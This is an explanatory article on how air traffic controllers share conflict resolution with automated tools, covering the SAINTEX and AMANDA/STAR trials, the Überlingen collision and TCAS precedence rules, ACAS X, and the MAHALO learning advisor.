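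*Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009) traces the difficulty of meeting that last request to SAINTEX and the controller defining a conflict differently, a problem that a better weather model would not have solved. SAINTEX treated a conflict as two aircraft, but a controller might include a third because of his plans or workload. Suppose he intends to turn A behind B because turning B would put it in the way of an aircraft he means to descend later. SAINTEX has no record of that intention, so it turns B, which resolves the conflict between A and B but spoils his plan for all three aircraft.

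The designers had debated whether to display SAINTEX's solution early or keep refining it until the last moment. They chose to display it as soon as one of the two aircraft entered the sector, even if it was not the best possible, so that the controller could check it and plan around it. This made SAINTEX fairly easy to follow, but if the controller disliked its strategy, he could only leave the whole conflict to SAINTEX or take it back, along with the work he had wanted to be rid of.

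### What two people need to have in common

The group's next project was AMANDA (Automation and Man-machine Delegation of Action). It began with the question of what controllers have in common when they share a conflict successfully.

Cooperation in Hoc's sense depends on managing interference between the agents' goals. Debernard and colleagues add that these are the goals of particular tasks, such as resolving one conflict, and that interference includes disagreement about the result or the means. To cooperate, an agent needs the know-how to do its own work and what the group calls know-how to cooperate, the ability to manage interference and make the other agent's work easier. SAINTEX had some of a controller's know-how but very little know-how to cooperate. Hoc warned that two agents can meet the definition unequally, and when one is a machine, most of the burden of cooperating falls on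 the human.

The two sides can notice a disagreement only if they have something to compare. According to Debernard and colleagues, each controller builds a frame of reference with five kinds of content, each leading to the next. In the crossing example, the information is that A and B are 40 and 42 miles from the crossing point, and the problem is that they will pass 1.4 miles apart. The strategy is to send B behind A. The solution is a particular turn at a particular time, and the command is the instruction the pilot receives. When two controllers share this content with each other, they build a common frame of reference, a shared understanding of the situation.

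A common frame of reference exists only in people's heads. The group wanted to give it a physical form in the common work space, the screen that controllers and machine share. Everyone who uses the work space has the extra work of keeping it up to date, comparing it with their own view, and settling any differences.

To decide what belonged on the screen, the researchers ran two experiments, called AMANDA V1, with controllers from the Bordeaux centre, using a simulator without an automated assistant. In one experiment, with seven pairs, they periodically stopped the traffic and asked the executive controllers what they intended to do next. They concluded that a tool should accept the problem as the controller has defined it, even when he has overlooked an aircraft, and then add what is missing. They also decided to show each problem on the ordinary radar image, with the aircraft concerned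 in colour and the others in grey, so that the controller could still see the rest of the sector.

The other experiment had six teams, each with one planner and two executives. Each executive had a fixed set of aircraft and could not instruct the other's, so the two had to talk when an aircraft from one set came into conflict with an aircraft from the other. The researchers coded what the executives told each other. In one exchange, at 09:10:28, an executive drew his colleague's attention to two aircraft, which was coded as volunteering a problem. Ten seconds later the colleague answered that one should turn behind the other, which was coded as volunteering a strategy.

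In 58 per cent of the coded exchanges, a controller volunteered something, and in 15 per cent he asked for something. The remaining 27 per cent dealt with finding or settling differences. The controllers settled 58 per cent of their differences by imposition, where one of them had his way, and 19 per cent by acceptance, where one adopted the other's view to save time or to help him. They negotiated over the other 23 per cent, giving explanations until one of them changed his mind. Strategy was the subject of 75 per cent of the negotiations. Impositions mostly concerned facts, problems, exact solutions and their execution.

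Timing also mattered. The researchers took the moment when an alarm would have sounded if nobody had intervened and divided the time around it into five-minute periods. One team exchanged a lot of information in the early periods and had very few differences to settle later. Another hardly spoke during the first two periods, began dealing with the problems only in the third, and was still settling differences when the conflict was becoming dangerous. Two teams are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that a work space should let controllers enter a problem long before they have a solution.

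The percentages also guided the division of work in the new system. A machine can offer information unprompted, and it can impose or accept a solution. But people negotiate by persuading each other with reasons, and Debernard and colleagues judged it very difficult to build a machine that could do the same. They therefore reserved strategy for the controllers. The data did not require this cautious choice, since a machine could also have proposed a strategy and dropped it whenever the controller objected.

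The figures are also limited to what the executives said aloud. In *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, Hoc and Carlier (2002) analysed the conversations of two executives who shared heavy traffic in one simulated sector. They concluded that the common frame of reference also helped the two to detect and resolve interference implicitly. Some of the most efficient cooperation may therefore barely appear in a count of spoken exchanges.

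### Handing over a strategy

The new tool, STAR, works by delegation, in which the controller hands over a piece of work together with the strategy for doing it. Under dynamic task allocation, SAINTEX received a conflict and solved it in its own way. In AMANDA V2, the platform built around STAR, the controller supplied the strategy directly, whereas later projects have tried to make a machine's solution match the controller's by having it learn from his past choices.

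But controllers seldom have a complete strategy when they first see a problem. They start with a rough idea and make it more precise by adding constraints, and the planner may begin a decision that the executive finishes. The work space therefore had to hold unfinished decisions. Guiost and colleagues describe a separate column for problems that a controller was still working on. The controller published a problem to the shared part of the screen only when he was sure of his diagnosis.

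Suppose a controller sees that flights AFR365 and AAL347 will come too close. He opens a cluster, a window for all the aircraft involved in one problem. It contains at least one pair in conflict, called a duel, and any other aircraft that would conflict with one of the pair if he resolved the duel. Which aircraft belong depends on his strategy, since one that is in the way if AFR365 turns left may not matter if AFR365 turns right. The controller therefore defines the cluster, whereas SAINTEX had defined its conflicts itself.

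He then enters a directive, such as "turn AFR365 behind AAL347". It identifies the aircraft and the type of manoeuvre, and may limit where the manoeuvre begins and ends, but contains no heading or time. The researchers took the types of manoeuvre from what they had seen controllers do in AMANDA V1.

Many trajectories would satisfy this directive. STAR calculates a sample of them, spaced by a fixed time step, because calculating every one would take too long. It ranks the sample by the controllers' preferences, the distance between the aircraft, the number of instructions, the number of deviations and the size of the largest deviation. The best trajectory appears in the cluster as one or more delayed instructions, for instance to turn AFR365 left by 30 degrees at 22:35.

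STAR also checks whether the new trajectory would bring AFR365 into conflict with another aircraft. If so, it adds that aircraft to the cluster as a warning. The controller may have overlooked the aircraft, or he may not yet have entered the directive that deals with it. He can then add a directive, mark an area that the trajectory must respect, or have STAR ignore the aircraft because he will deal with it himself. Debernard and colleagues call this "negotiation", in quotation marks. STAR can show which aircraft is in the way, but it cannot give reasons for a different strategy, and the controller cannot enter his reasons for preferring his own.

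Finally, the executive decides whether to delegate the instruction. If he does, STAR waits for the right moment, checks once more that the instruction will not create a new conflict, and sends it. A controller can also write a delayed instruction himself and leave only the waiting, checking and sending to STAR.

In the crossing example, if STAR had been directed to turn A behind B, it would have lengthened A's path and left B alone. The controller keeps authority over the strategy, and STAR may send only what he has delegated. Within one problem, human and machine can split the work, complement each other or compare results, which covers all of Schmidt's forms of cooperation.

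### Three pairs and twice the traffic

Six professional controllers, working in three pairs, used AMANDA V2 for two days each. After training, every pair completed three 45-minute sessions with 36 to 42 aircraft, double the usual number. The sessions differed in who did what, and the researchers varied the session order and the traffic from pair to pair.

- In condition A, the researchers disconnected STAR, and the controllers had only the common work space.
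- In condition B, the planner created the clusters and chose the strategies. The executive accepted, changed or refused the resulting trajectory and decided whether to delegate it.
- In condition C, the planner created the clusters, but the executive chose the strategies and also decided whether to delegate.

The controllers used the work space to create at least one cluster for 93 per cent of the conflicts, even though this took effort and they had twice the usual traffic. They used STAR more selectively. In conditions B and C, 75 per cent of the clusters received a directive or a delayed instruction. The executives delegated 63 per cent of those to STAR, but only 24 per cent of the delegated ones completely. Out of every 100 clusters, about 47 were delegated to STAR, including about 11 that were delegated completely.

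Delegation was usually incomplete because of the return to course. STAR turned the aircraft, then waited until its safety margin allowed it to send the aircraft back to its route. In many cases the executive decided earlier that the way was clear and gave the instruction himself. Debernard and colleagues take this as a sign that executives were monitoring the conflicts properly. It is also a sign that they had not gained much free time, since they had to follow a conflict closely to notice that an aircraft could turn back early.

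Executives may have been more willing to delegate their own strategies than the planner's. Clusters with a directive or delayed instruction made up 85 per cent in condition B, where the planner prepared the strategies, and 65 per cent in condition C, where the executives chose them. The share delegated was 41 per cent in B and 56 per cent in C. If these are all percentages of the total number of clusters, which would fit the overall figures, the executives delegated about 48 per cent of the planner's strategies and about 86 per cent of their own. They had objected to SAINTEX because it had its own strategy, and they may have felt some of the same reluctance towards a colleague's. However, when they did delegate in condition B, they more often did so completely. Both patterns could be due to chance, as there were only three pairs.

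STAR was meant to reduce workload, but when the controllers again completed the Task Load Index, their ratings showed no significant reduction. The only significant difference was that they found condition C more demanding than condition A. In C, the executive had to choose strategies, enter them and judge STAR's answers, while in A the executive worked without STAR. Debernard and colleagues recommend condition B as the best compromise, partly because it did not differ significantly from A.

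That is a weak reason with only six controllers. The researchers used Wilcoxon's test, which looks at the direction and size of each change. With each controller compared with himself, there are 64 possible patterns of increases and decreases. Chance alone makes all six scores move the same way in 2 of the 64, or about 3 per cent of the time. If even one score moves the other way, the figure rises above the usual 5 per cent limit. So if the researchers ran a two-sided test of this kind, all six controllers found C harder than A, which is a fairly clear result. But five of the six could also have found B harder than A without the difference being significant.

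A count of the controllers' actions gives condition B more support. In B they sent far fewer instructions to aircraft than in condition A, because STAR sent some for them, and they did more on the work space. The planner's activity rose, while the executive's stayed about the same. The planner had seemed to have less to do than the executive in A, so B distributed the work more evenly. In condition C the executive was busier than he had been without STAR. However, the count treats every action as equal and does not measure how much thought each one took.

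STAR also increased fuel use slightly. In 66 per cent of the comparisons, aircraft used 1 to 2 per cent less fuel in condition A. Debernard and colleagues attribute this to the safety margin, since STAR planned for at least 12 miles between aircraft where the standard was 6. In the crossing example, aircraft B has to fly about 6.5 extra miles, or 49 seconds, to pass 6 miles behind aircraft A, and 15 extra miles, or 112 seconds, to pass 12 miles behind. The margin explains both the additional fuel and the executives' habit of taking aircraft back early, so a smaller one might have improved both results. However, it would have required more accurate predictions of aircraft positions.

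Guiost and colleagues report that the safety net, the last-resort conflict alert, never went off in these trials despite the doubled traffic. Debernard and colleagues stress that the controllers managed twice the existing traffic with AMANDA V2. Neither result shows that AMANDA V2 was the reason, because no pair handled the same traffic with ordinary equipment. Even condition A included the common work space. The trials of SPECTRA's second version did include a session without help, in which controllers lost separation 13 times, but they used a different sector, different traffic and a different measure of error.

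The trial shows that controllers can express their intentions as clusters and directives under heavy load, and that a machine can turn those directives into instructions they are willing to send. Only the comparison between A and B isolates STAR under the recommended division of work. With STAR, controllers gave fewer instructions but did more work on the screen, fuel use was slightly higher, and there was no measurable relief. Whether the work space itself brings any benefit has not been measured.

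The controllers found the interface awkward, mainly because entering a directive took too many steps. A later paper, *AMANDA V3*, reports that they nevertheless liked the tool very much, and proposes extending the common work space to the planners of two neighbouring sectors. Guiost and colleagues explain that this was necessary because controllers did not have the previous sector's solutions, and so could not be sure how aircraft would enter their own. The group planned to share only the relevant solutions, to avoid filling the screen with another sector's problems. *Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers Decisions* (Annebicque, Crévits and colleagues, 2008) studies controllers' decisions as choices between several criteria, as a basis for further tools. Debernard and colleagues also wanted a larger trial, with enough controllers for a proper statistical analysis.

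## The Überlingen collision: two sources of command with the same goal

STAR could send only the instructions that a controller had delegated to it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the safety net on board airliners, commands pilots without involving the controller. TCAS and the controller share the goal of preventing collisions, and they rarely command the same aircraft at once, because TCAS gives no commands while aircraft are properly separated. They did so on the night of 1 July 2002 over Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev 154 to descend. TCAS then commanded the Tupolev to climb and a Boeing 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

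### How TCAS works

AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, traces the American requirement for TCAS to a 1986 collision, when a light aircraft hit an airliner over Cerritos, California. TCAS needs no ground equipment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and they reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes to arrive, and finds its bearing with a directional antenna. Repeated replies show how fast the other aircraft is closing and whether it is climbing or descending.

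Every second, TCAS recalculates the time left until the closest point of approach. In its simplest form, this is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the predicted vertical distance at that point is too small, the remaining time determines which advisory, if any, the pilots hear. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the German investigators' account of the collision, gives the thresholds above flight level 200 as 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory.

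A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but not to manoeuvre yet. A resolution advisory commands a vertical manoeuvre, typically a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, which the pilot should begin within five seconds. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. Each crew hears only its own command. If the danger persists, TCAS can command a rate of 2,500 feet per minute, and under certain conditions it can reverse the direction.

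The Überlingen data match this description closely. The aircraft were closing at about 718 knots, or a fifth of a mile per second. The traffic advisories came at 9.94 miles, about 50 seconds before the collision, and the resolution advisories at 7.11 miles, about 36 seconds before it. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so TCAS advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, which would keep their paths from crossing. If both pilots had reacted after five seconds and taken a few more seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft would have moved about 700 feet, leaving about 1,400 feet between them. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, confirmed that the first advisories would have produced a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed them.

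### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were at flight level 360, on tracks that crossed at a right angle. The Tupolev's crew first called the Zurich control centre at 21:30:11 (Universal Time), when the aircraft were about 64 miles apart. The controller did not notice the conflict at first. He needed to instruct the Tupolev by 21:33:49 for it to descend to level 350 at a normal rate before separation fell below the minimum, but he did so a minute later.

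| Time | Seconds left | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 350 | | |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | Finishes the instruction | Begins to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | Begins to repeat the instruction | Acknowledges it and continues down | Is starting down |
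| 21:35:10 | 22 | | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | Is dealing with a third aircraft | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor, who was the pilot in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, which cut the discussion short. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already given them a way to avoid the other aircraft. By the time the advisory came, they had decided to descend and started doing so.

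Either command alone would have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when it hit the Boeing, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed well above the Tupolev. The two solutions cancelled each other out, as in the crossing example, but here one aircraft also received contradictory orders. The rule that only one control unit may control a flight did not prevent this conflict, because TCAS is not a control unit.

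Each party had part of the information needed to see the problem. The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the Boeing for more than a minute before the first advisory. They had seen its lights, and their TCAS display had shown it at their own altitude. The display did not show that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend. The controller also told them that the traffic was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, to the left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. At night and at that altitude, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height and path by eye well enough to choose a manoeuvre.

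The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when TCAS commanded the descent, because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He was on the same radio frequency as the Tupolev. In a dissenting statement published with the report, Russia argued that the Boeing's crew heard the controller's instructions and had a real chance to avoid the collision. The BFU found that the crew had reacted correctly. The BFU's judgement seems fairer, because the captain would have had to deduce from another crew's radio traffic that TCAS was sending him the wrong way, and then disobey it, which his manual prohibited.

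The controller was not shown either advisory. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and at 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at level 359, within the normal tolerance for 360. The next update, eight seconds before the collision, was the first to show the Boeing descending. By then he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and moved to another workstation. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, once the frequency was free. Part of the message was garbled because both pilots spoke at once, and the rest overlapped with a call from an Airbus on the other workstation's frequency.

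### Why TCAS had to act at all

Air traffic control should have resolved the conflict before TCAS issued a warning. Two controllers were on duty that night for all of Zurich's airspace, but one was resting, an unofficial practice that management had tolerated for years. The other had to act as executive controller, planning controller and, in part, supervisor. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, using a second screen and a second radio frequency.

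Technicians were reorganising the sectors at the same time and had put the radar system into a reduced mode. It still showed the aircraft, but the separation minimum rose from 5 to 7 miles. The controller did not realise that this mode also disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible alert went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it, and by then the controller already knew about the conflict.

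The main telephone lines were also out of service, and because the backup system was faulty, the Zurich controller kept trying to reach Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own conflict alert at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. They considered the international emergency frequency unsuitable because the rules required them to coordinate with the Zurich controller first.

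The cockpit instructions were also unclear. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the worldwide rules, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in a largely technical annex. Its operating procedures left pilots their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual forbade manoeuvres contrary to TCAS but described air traffic control as the main protection against collision, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. A crew could take "backup" to mean that TCAS mattered only if the controller had done nothing. The Boeing's crew had clearer instructions and, unlike the Tupolev's crew, had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

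The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's manoeuvre contrary to its advisory. It also cited the poor integration of TCAS into aviation, the failure to keep the night workstations staffed, and management's tolerance of one controller working alone. The states involved disagreed about the emphasis. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted stronger criticism of the Swiss management. Management's own conditions for single-controller work included properly functioning radar and communications and a working visual alert. Switzerland wanted to add that the Tupolev was still descending at about 1,900 feet per minute when it passed its assigned level. The aircraft collided 110 feet below that level. In FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss air navigation company, Skyguide, accepts that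 it had not run its training and safety management properly.

### The earlier warning and the new rule

A very similar conflict had occurred in Japan seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend, but used the wrong flight number and instructed a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 instead. TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending as the controller had instructed, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. The pilots could see each other's aircraft in daylight and manoeuvred at the last moment, and the aircraft passed a little over 100 metres apart. The 747's violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision.

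The near miss had shown that coordinated advisories are safe only if both crews obey them. If one crew follows the controller instead, the other crew can cause a collision by obeying its advisory. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it. Under ICAO's amended procedures of November 2003, pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

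The rule gives TCAS priority for the last half minute or so before a possible collision. The BFU argues that pilots have no better basis for a decision at that point and no time to check with the controller. This is a good argument for aircraft that TCAS can detect. The rule's main weakness is that one crew can still undo the avoidance plan by disobeying, so the safety of a crew that obeys depends on the other crew's training.

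The controller's duties also have to change while pilots follow an advisory. Under the ICAO rules already in force in 2002, once an aircraft left its clearance to comply with an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. He became responsible again after acknowledging that the crew had resumed the clearance, or after they had acknowledged a new one. At Überlingen, the Boeing left its level a few seconds after 21:34:56. Read literally, the rules meant that the controller was no longer responsible for separating the pair when he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, but he had no way of knowing this. Under the later wording, his responsibility also ends when the pilot reports an advisory, which he can recognise if he hears the report. He must then not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports being clear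 of the conflict.

### When one crew does not obey

TCAS could already reverse its commands in 2002, but only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude, in the direction that favoured the reversal. The designers had set these limits so that frequent reversals would not undermine pilots' trust. The Boeing and the Tupolev were less than 100 feet apart in altitude as they descended, so TCAS did not reverse its commands.

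Engineers had developed a modification to TCAS before the accident. Eurocontrol simulated the collision with the modified system and found that it would have reversed the first advisory. If the Boeing's crew had responded, their aircraft would have climbed while the Tupolev continued down, leaving enough vertical distance between them. A later form of this logic went into TCAS version 7.1, which became mandatory in Europe in 2015. It monitors whether the aircraft are following their coordinated advisories and can reverse the command to one if the other keeps going the wrong way. This adds a safeguard for cases where a crew does not follow TCAS as the rule of precedence requires.

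### Should the controller see the advisory?

In 2004 the BFU recommended developing a way to send resolution advisories to controllers automatically. TCAS equipment already included such a link, but nobody had activated it. The Überlingen collision is a strong argument for using it, because the voice report came late and the controller missed it. If he had known that TCAS was already giving the crews instructions, he would probably not have repeated the order that ended the discussion in the Tupolev's cockpit.

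It is less certain that a display would have reached the controller in time. If it had refreshed every 12 seconds, like his radar picture, it could have shown the advisories at 21:35:00 at the earliest, four seconds after they were issued and three seconds before he spoke again. Any delay in the link could have used up those three seconds. The display would also have had to keep working during the technical work that had disabled his visual conflict alert.

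A displayed advisory shows what TCAS has commanded, which may differ from what the pilot is doing. At Überlingen, the controller would have read "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. He might have been tempted to intervene, although the BFU doubts that he could have found an instruction certain to work in the time left. The responsibility rule depends on the aircraft leaving its clearance or the pilot making a report, so a controller who sees only a symbol may not know whether he is still responsible. If the symbol also appears for advisories that require no change of path, it may distract him from other traffic.

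In the 2000s, Eurocontrol ran simulations with controllers to examine displaying TCAS advisories on their screens, in a feasibility study called FARADS. The study did not lead to a worldwide requirement. Some air navigation providers now display the advisories, and others rely on the pilot's report. The argument for a display is strongest when its purpose is only to stop the controller from contradicting TCAS. A brief look at the screen is enough for that, but the controller also needs a rule for how the symbol affects his own authority.

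### ACAS X: choosing by expected cost

ACAS X, the American successor to TCAS, replaces much of the hand-written logic with a calculation. SKYbrary's *ACAS X* (2025) describes how its developers optimise the advisories before the system flies, using dynamic programming, a method of working backwards from possible outcomes. The standard published through EUROCAE (2023), a European body for aviation equipment standards, divides the system into one part that tracks the surrounding aircraft and another that chooses the advisory.

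For the second part, the developers describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time left and any advisory already in force. Together these make up a state, s. A probabilistic model gives the chance P(s′ | s, a) that advisory a will lead from s to a new state s′ one second later. It allows for aircraft that change course unexpectedly and pilots who respond late or not at all. The developers then assign costs: a very high one for a collision, and smaller ones for alerting or reversing. The expected cost of choosing a in state s is

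Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is the cost of the best choice a′ from there. Starting at the moment of closest approach and working backwards, a computer fills in a table of these costs.

In flight, the system does not know the exact state, because its measurements contain errors. It therefore averages the costs in the table over the states the aircraft might be in, giving likelier ones more weight, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and an alert 100. If silence carries a 2 per cent risk of collision and a climb advisory 0.1 per cent, silence costs 200 and the advisory 110, so the system commands a climb. If the risk under silence is only 0.5 per cent, silence costs 50, and the system waits a second and calculates again. (The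 numbers are invented, but the trade-off is the real one.)

The same calculation can produce a reversal. If a crew keeps descending against its advisory, the expected cost of the current plan rises until another plan has a lower one. The result still depends on how well the model represents disobedient crews, and somebody has to decide how many unnecessary alerts are worth one avoided collision. An engineer can read the old 100-foot condition and see why TCAS failed to reverse, which is harder to do with a large table of costs.

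The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, can work alongside existing TCAS and gives pilots familiar displays, according to FlightGlobal. It is also meant to reduce unnecessary alerts. Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that, since March 2025, European rules have accepted either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1 on aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes.

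In the United States, the pressure to go further comes from the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025. In its final report on the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended for the first time that the FAA mandate ACAS X, The Air Current reports. A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) covers how the system would work with existing equipment, including on helicopters, and how to align certification with other countries. Another proposal would require the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, in the controlled airspace around the busiest American airports. When AIN described that proposal in June 2026, it depended on an ACAS Xr standard that was still unpublished.

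## MAHALO: a learning system that imitates the controller and shows its reasons

ACAS X issues the command with the lowest expected cost, regardless of what the pilot or controller would have preferred. That makes sense half a minute before a collision. Several minutes earlier, a conflict usually has more than one safe solution, and many controllers prefer a particular one. In the AMANDA project, the controller told the machine which strategy to follow. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and their partners tried to remove that step by having the machine propose the solution the controller would have chosen.

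They call this match strategic conformance. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines it as the degree to which a machine's behaviour and apparent underlying operations match those of the human. Because the operations need only appear to match, a machine that reaches the controller's solution by an entirely different route still conforms. The practical argument for conformance is that optimising tools such as ARC2000 often solve conflicts in ways that contradict controllers' rules of thumb, and a tool that controllers refuse to use brings no benefit, however good its solutions.

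### Advice from an earlier self

Nobody could build a machine that was sure to solve conflicts like a particular controller, so the first experiment, MUFASA, deceived its participants. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, three of them trainees, solved a series of conflicts by hand. In the fourth week they returned to work with what they believed was an automated adviser, but its advice was recorded from controllers' solutions. Half of the time, controllers received their own earlier solution to the same conflict. Otherwise they received a colleague's solution, which also worked but differed in the aircraft chosen, the type of manoeuvre or the direction of the turn.

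To hide the repetition, the researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed the points where aircraft entered and left. Each scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times normal speed and contained one planned conflict, with all aircraft at the same level. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9. Heavy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suspects that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully, so a high acceptance rate does not necessarily indicate good advice or good judgement.

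The experiment also varied the system's authority. If the controller ignored advice for 15 seconds, the advice expired in one version and took effect in the other. This made no detectable difference, because controllers seldom let the time run out.

Controllers rejected 64 (25 per cent) of the 256 replays of their own work. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* gives 61, but only 64 fits the thesis's total of 337 acceptances out of 512.) The researchers had told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. The experiment therefore measured whether controllers liked safe advice, not whether they would catch a dangerous error.

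### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for an explanation with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. To test for a possible prejudice against machines, they gave the five experienced controllers advice labelled as coming from either a controller or automation. The five accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so there were almost no rejections to compare. In a questionnaire, they rated the solutions labelled as human as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two respondents admitted they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

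Another possibility was that the display did not explain the advice well enough. The nine trainees used two displays, one of which showed more about the surrounding traffic. They said the more detailed display helped them understand the advice, but they did not accept more advice when using it. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

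Inconsistency is the more convincing explanation. Each of the fourteen controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times, and their consistency depended on how closely the researchers compared their solutions. Seven always turned one aircraft behind the other and four always turned one in front, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin pooled the data from three experiments and also found that controllers were fairly consistent in their strategy but not in the direction or size of the turn. An exact replay of a controller's earlier solution may therefore not be what the controller wants the second time. This suggests that a machine should imitate strategies, the level at which STAR also took its directives.

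### A picture that controller and machine share

MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), a SESAR project that ended in November 2022, set out to replace the recordings with machine learning. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) explains the technical design. The design centres on the Solution Space Diagram, which shows which headings and speeds would bring an aircraft into conflict. The diagram is both a display for the controller and the input for the machine.

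In the crossing example, if A flies east and B flies north, the distance between them is √(40² + 42²), or 58 miles.

The calculation begins with A's velocity relative to B. If it points close enough to B, the two will come within 5 miles of each other. These directions form a wedge around the line from A to B, with a half-angle of arcsin(5/58), or 4.9 degrees. On their present courses, A's relative velocity is 1.4 degrees away from that line, well inside the wedge.

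Controllers assign actual headings and speeds, so relative velocities are of little use to them. Adding B's velocity to every point in the wedge turns it into the set of A's own velocities that lead to a conflict. The last step removes the speeds that A cannot fly, leaving a ring around the aircraft that covers every heading at every speed between its lowest and highest. The conflicting part of the ring is shown in colour.

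The same steps produce a diagram for B. At its present speed, B has to turn at least 7.1 degrees left to pass behind A or 12.7 degrees right to pass in front, and all headings in between are blocked. If a third aircraft were nearby, its wedge would block another part of the ring, and the controller could see which options remained without calculating each pair separately.

The diagram leaves out altitude, although level changes are the most common way to resolve conflicts en route. It shows how to avoid the other aircraft but not when to return to course, which was the part of the job that executives using STAR often took back. The original version also did not show the desired heading or the time left before separation was lost, but the designers can add a line for the heading and different colours for the time.

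### Learning one controller's choices

MAHALO imitates controllers using supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. The input is the front half of the diagram, reduced to 128 by 64 pixels and rotated so that the aircraft's current heading points up. Three convolutional layers, each followed by a step that condenses the result, detect small patterns in the image. Two more layers combine these patterns and assign a probability to each possible answer.

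During training, the network receives a diagram and the action the controller took. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that action. If p is 0.2, the error is 1.61, and if p is 0.8, it is 0.22. The training program adjusts the network little by little to reduce the error, so the network learns to predict what the controller would do.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports that the possible answers in the field studies were sixteen bands of headings between 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right, most of them five degrees wide. Choosing a band is safer than averaging the controllers' headings. If half of the controllers turn B 13 degrees left and the other half turn it 19 degrees right, the average is 3 degrees right, which does not resolve the conflict.

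The researchers planned to train one network per controller, but each controller had supplied only 36 solutions, six to each of six conflicts, and the networks did not learn reliably from so few. They therefore built the personal models by hand, looking for patterns in how each controller had solved the repeated conflicts. Only the group model was a trained network. It was trained on 720 solutions for the Italian study and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which also used the Italian data.

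A network can in principle be trained to imitate one person. In an earlier experiment with twelve novices by van Rooijen and others, cited by Westin and colleagues, personal networks predicted people's choices better than a network trained on everyone's. They worked best for people who solved conflicts consistently. But the MAHALO field studies used hand-made imitations, so their results concern the value of personal advice, not how well a machine can learn to give it.

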